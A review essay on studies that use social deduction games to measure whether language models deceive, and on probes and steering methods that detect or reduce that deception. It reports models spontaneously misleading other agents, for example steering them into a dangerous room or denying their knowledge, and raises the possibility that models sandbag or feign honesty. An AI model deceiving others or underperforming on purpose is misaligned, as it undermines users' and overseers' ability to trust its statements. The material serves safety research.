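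*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) assigns "near-zero ecological validity" to a program that deceives by manipulating opponents' estimates of who holds which role. This means that we can learn almost nothing from it about deception in natural settings. The method needs a fixed set of players with identifiable roles and opponents who update their beliefs in a particular way. The objection is fair for a program that can do nothing else, but it is weaker for a language model, which can use the same persuasive writing in a game and in an email.

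Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the best-known defence in *Among Us*. They acknowledge that winning the game requires deception, but consider it a good proxy for how agents might act when deception helps them reach a goal. They explain the rules and objectives in the prompts without telling the impostors to lie, so the models have to work out that lying would help and what to say.

That defence supports using games to measure capability, meaning how well a model can deceive when it tries. It gives much less support for using them to measure inclination, meaning whether a model would deceive somebody who hadn't agreed to play. A poor result is ambiguous even as a measure of capability, because the model may be holding back. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso mention that future models might pretend to play honestly.

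Measuring an AI's inclination to lie requires a game in which honesty is a real option. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents competing for resources announced what they would do next. Without permission to lie, 44% of their announcements were false, and with permission the figure rose to 65%. Permission clearly had an effect, but most of the false announcements didn't depend on it. These figures count every announcement that didn't match the agent's next action, so they include changes of plan as well as lies.

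*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) removes the deceptive role. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one where an agent loses a point. Food is worth more to an agent that doesn't share it. One agent knows which room is dangerous, and nobody tells it to deceive the others. Eight models each played this informed agent in 49 games. They behaved deceptively in 73% of games, ranging from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

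The definition is broad enough to include staying silent, which is mostly what Grok 4.6 did. The two Claude models usually went further and proposed the dangerous room to another agent. When all the agents knew that one of them was informed, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. But outright false statements became more common, mainly because Grok 4.6 denied knowing anything.

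These results show that models with similar general abilities can differ greatly in how readily they deceive, which a Werewolf win rate wouldn't reveal. The results don't fully answer the critics, because agents are told to maximise their scores and told that the informed agent's knowledge is secret. Casey and colleagues accept that a model may take the consequences less seriously in a game. When they told the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5 changed much, from 100% to 76%. The other models may not have cared about the consequences, or may not have believed they were real.

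A Werewolf trial could similarly weaken the licence to lie by forbidding lies without enforcing the ban. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) does this with a variant of Secret Hitler that has a law against lying but lets the incoming president pardon offenders.

### Whether skill at deception carries over

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had 18 models play 2,054 games of Among Us, each with five crewmates and two impostors. They call a model's rating as an impostor its Deception Elo and its rating as a crewmate its Detection Elo. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did especially well as impostors but were no better than smaller models as crewmates. They conclude that frontier models are improving more at deception than at detection.

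Both ratings are relative to the other models, so they don't measure any model's absolute level of either skill. The first is also based on wins, which Mirakhor's later results suggest are a poor guide to deception. In Mirakhor's experiments, larger models improved at detection but not at deception. The two experiments used different models and software, which may explain part of the disagreement, but Mirakhor measured deception more directly.

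Training can make a model better at playing a wolf. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a small Qwen model learned by playing every role against itself, and its wolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Of the wolves who survived to the end, 59% had posed as a plausible villager role, compared with 35% of those eliminated earlier.

The improvement doesn't always extend even to other hidden-role games. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) found that rewarding models for winning didn't reliably improve their play across a range of such games. The gains were larger in games with more structured feedback and smaller in those built around elimination or clues. Nobody seems to have tested whether a model trained to win at Werewolf then lies to its users more often or more convincingly.

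### Whether lie detectors carry over

One kind of deception detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on examples from outside the game Among Us, including answers to factual questions under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then applied the probes to Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, as it played the game. The probes scored a deceptive case higher than an honest one more than 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

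That result may overstate how well the probe transfers from instructed lies to lies in a game. In this data, deception and being an impostor nearly coincide, so a probe that only recognised impostors would also score well. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this possibility. Smith and colleagues raise the same problem with Werewolf, where a lie detector could succeed by detecting wolves. To rule this out, a researcher could compare a wolf's true statements with the same wolf's false ones.

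Smith and colleagues also suggest a test that doesn't require labelling individual lies. The researcher gives the detector to one side and measures how many more games that side wins than it does without the detector. The random-elimination baseline can't replace this comparison, because the village may already beat that baseline without the detector. The detector should also work in related games and tell the players something they couldn't learn by reading the wolves' private reasoning.

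Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Telling FIBS* that a probe can detect more than a role. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, some of them from deception games, and tested them on agents doing other work. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal. The denial was true for one and false for the other, and the best probe told them apart almost perfectly. But games made up less than a fifth of the training data, so the result doesn't show that examples from games alone would be enough. The probes are also meant to detect statements the model believes are false, so they could miss a wolf that misleads people with true statements.

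Detecting a lie and preventing it seem to be different problems. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found a pattern of internal activity that identified impostors very well, but when they adjusted it to make a model more honest, the impostors either behaved as before or produced nonsense. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that success at detection and success at control do not always occur together.

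Newer methods do better. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a way of shifting a model's internal activity towards honesty, which raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on an honesty test from 53.6% to 81.2%. Casey and colleagues applied the method to a Qwen model in Four Bridges, using adjustments developed in other settings. Deceptive behaviour fell from 86% of games to none when the adjustment was strongest. Training the model to be honest, again in other settings, reduced it to 6%. Both methods carried over to the game, which is a good reason to think that deception in games has something in common with deception elsewhere.

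Researchers could use the same technique to measure how many games wolves win by lying. They would make the wolves more honest and measure the drop in their win rate, but would also have to check that the wolves still play competently. In Four Bridges, the steered agent got a food room to itself in only 27% of games, down from 80%, and Casey and colleagues couldn't rule out that steering had made it less capable as well as more honest. In Werewolf, games against random voters would help to separate these effects, because honesty doesn't reduce a wolf's chance of winning there and any drop must come from worse coordination.
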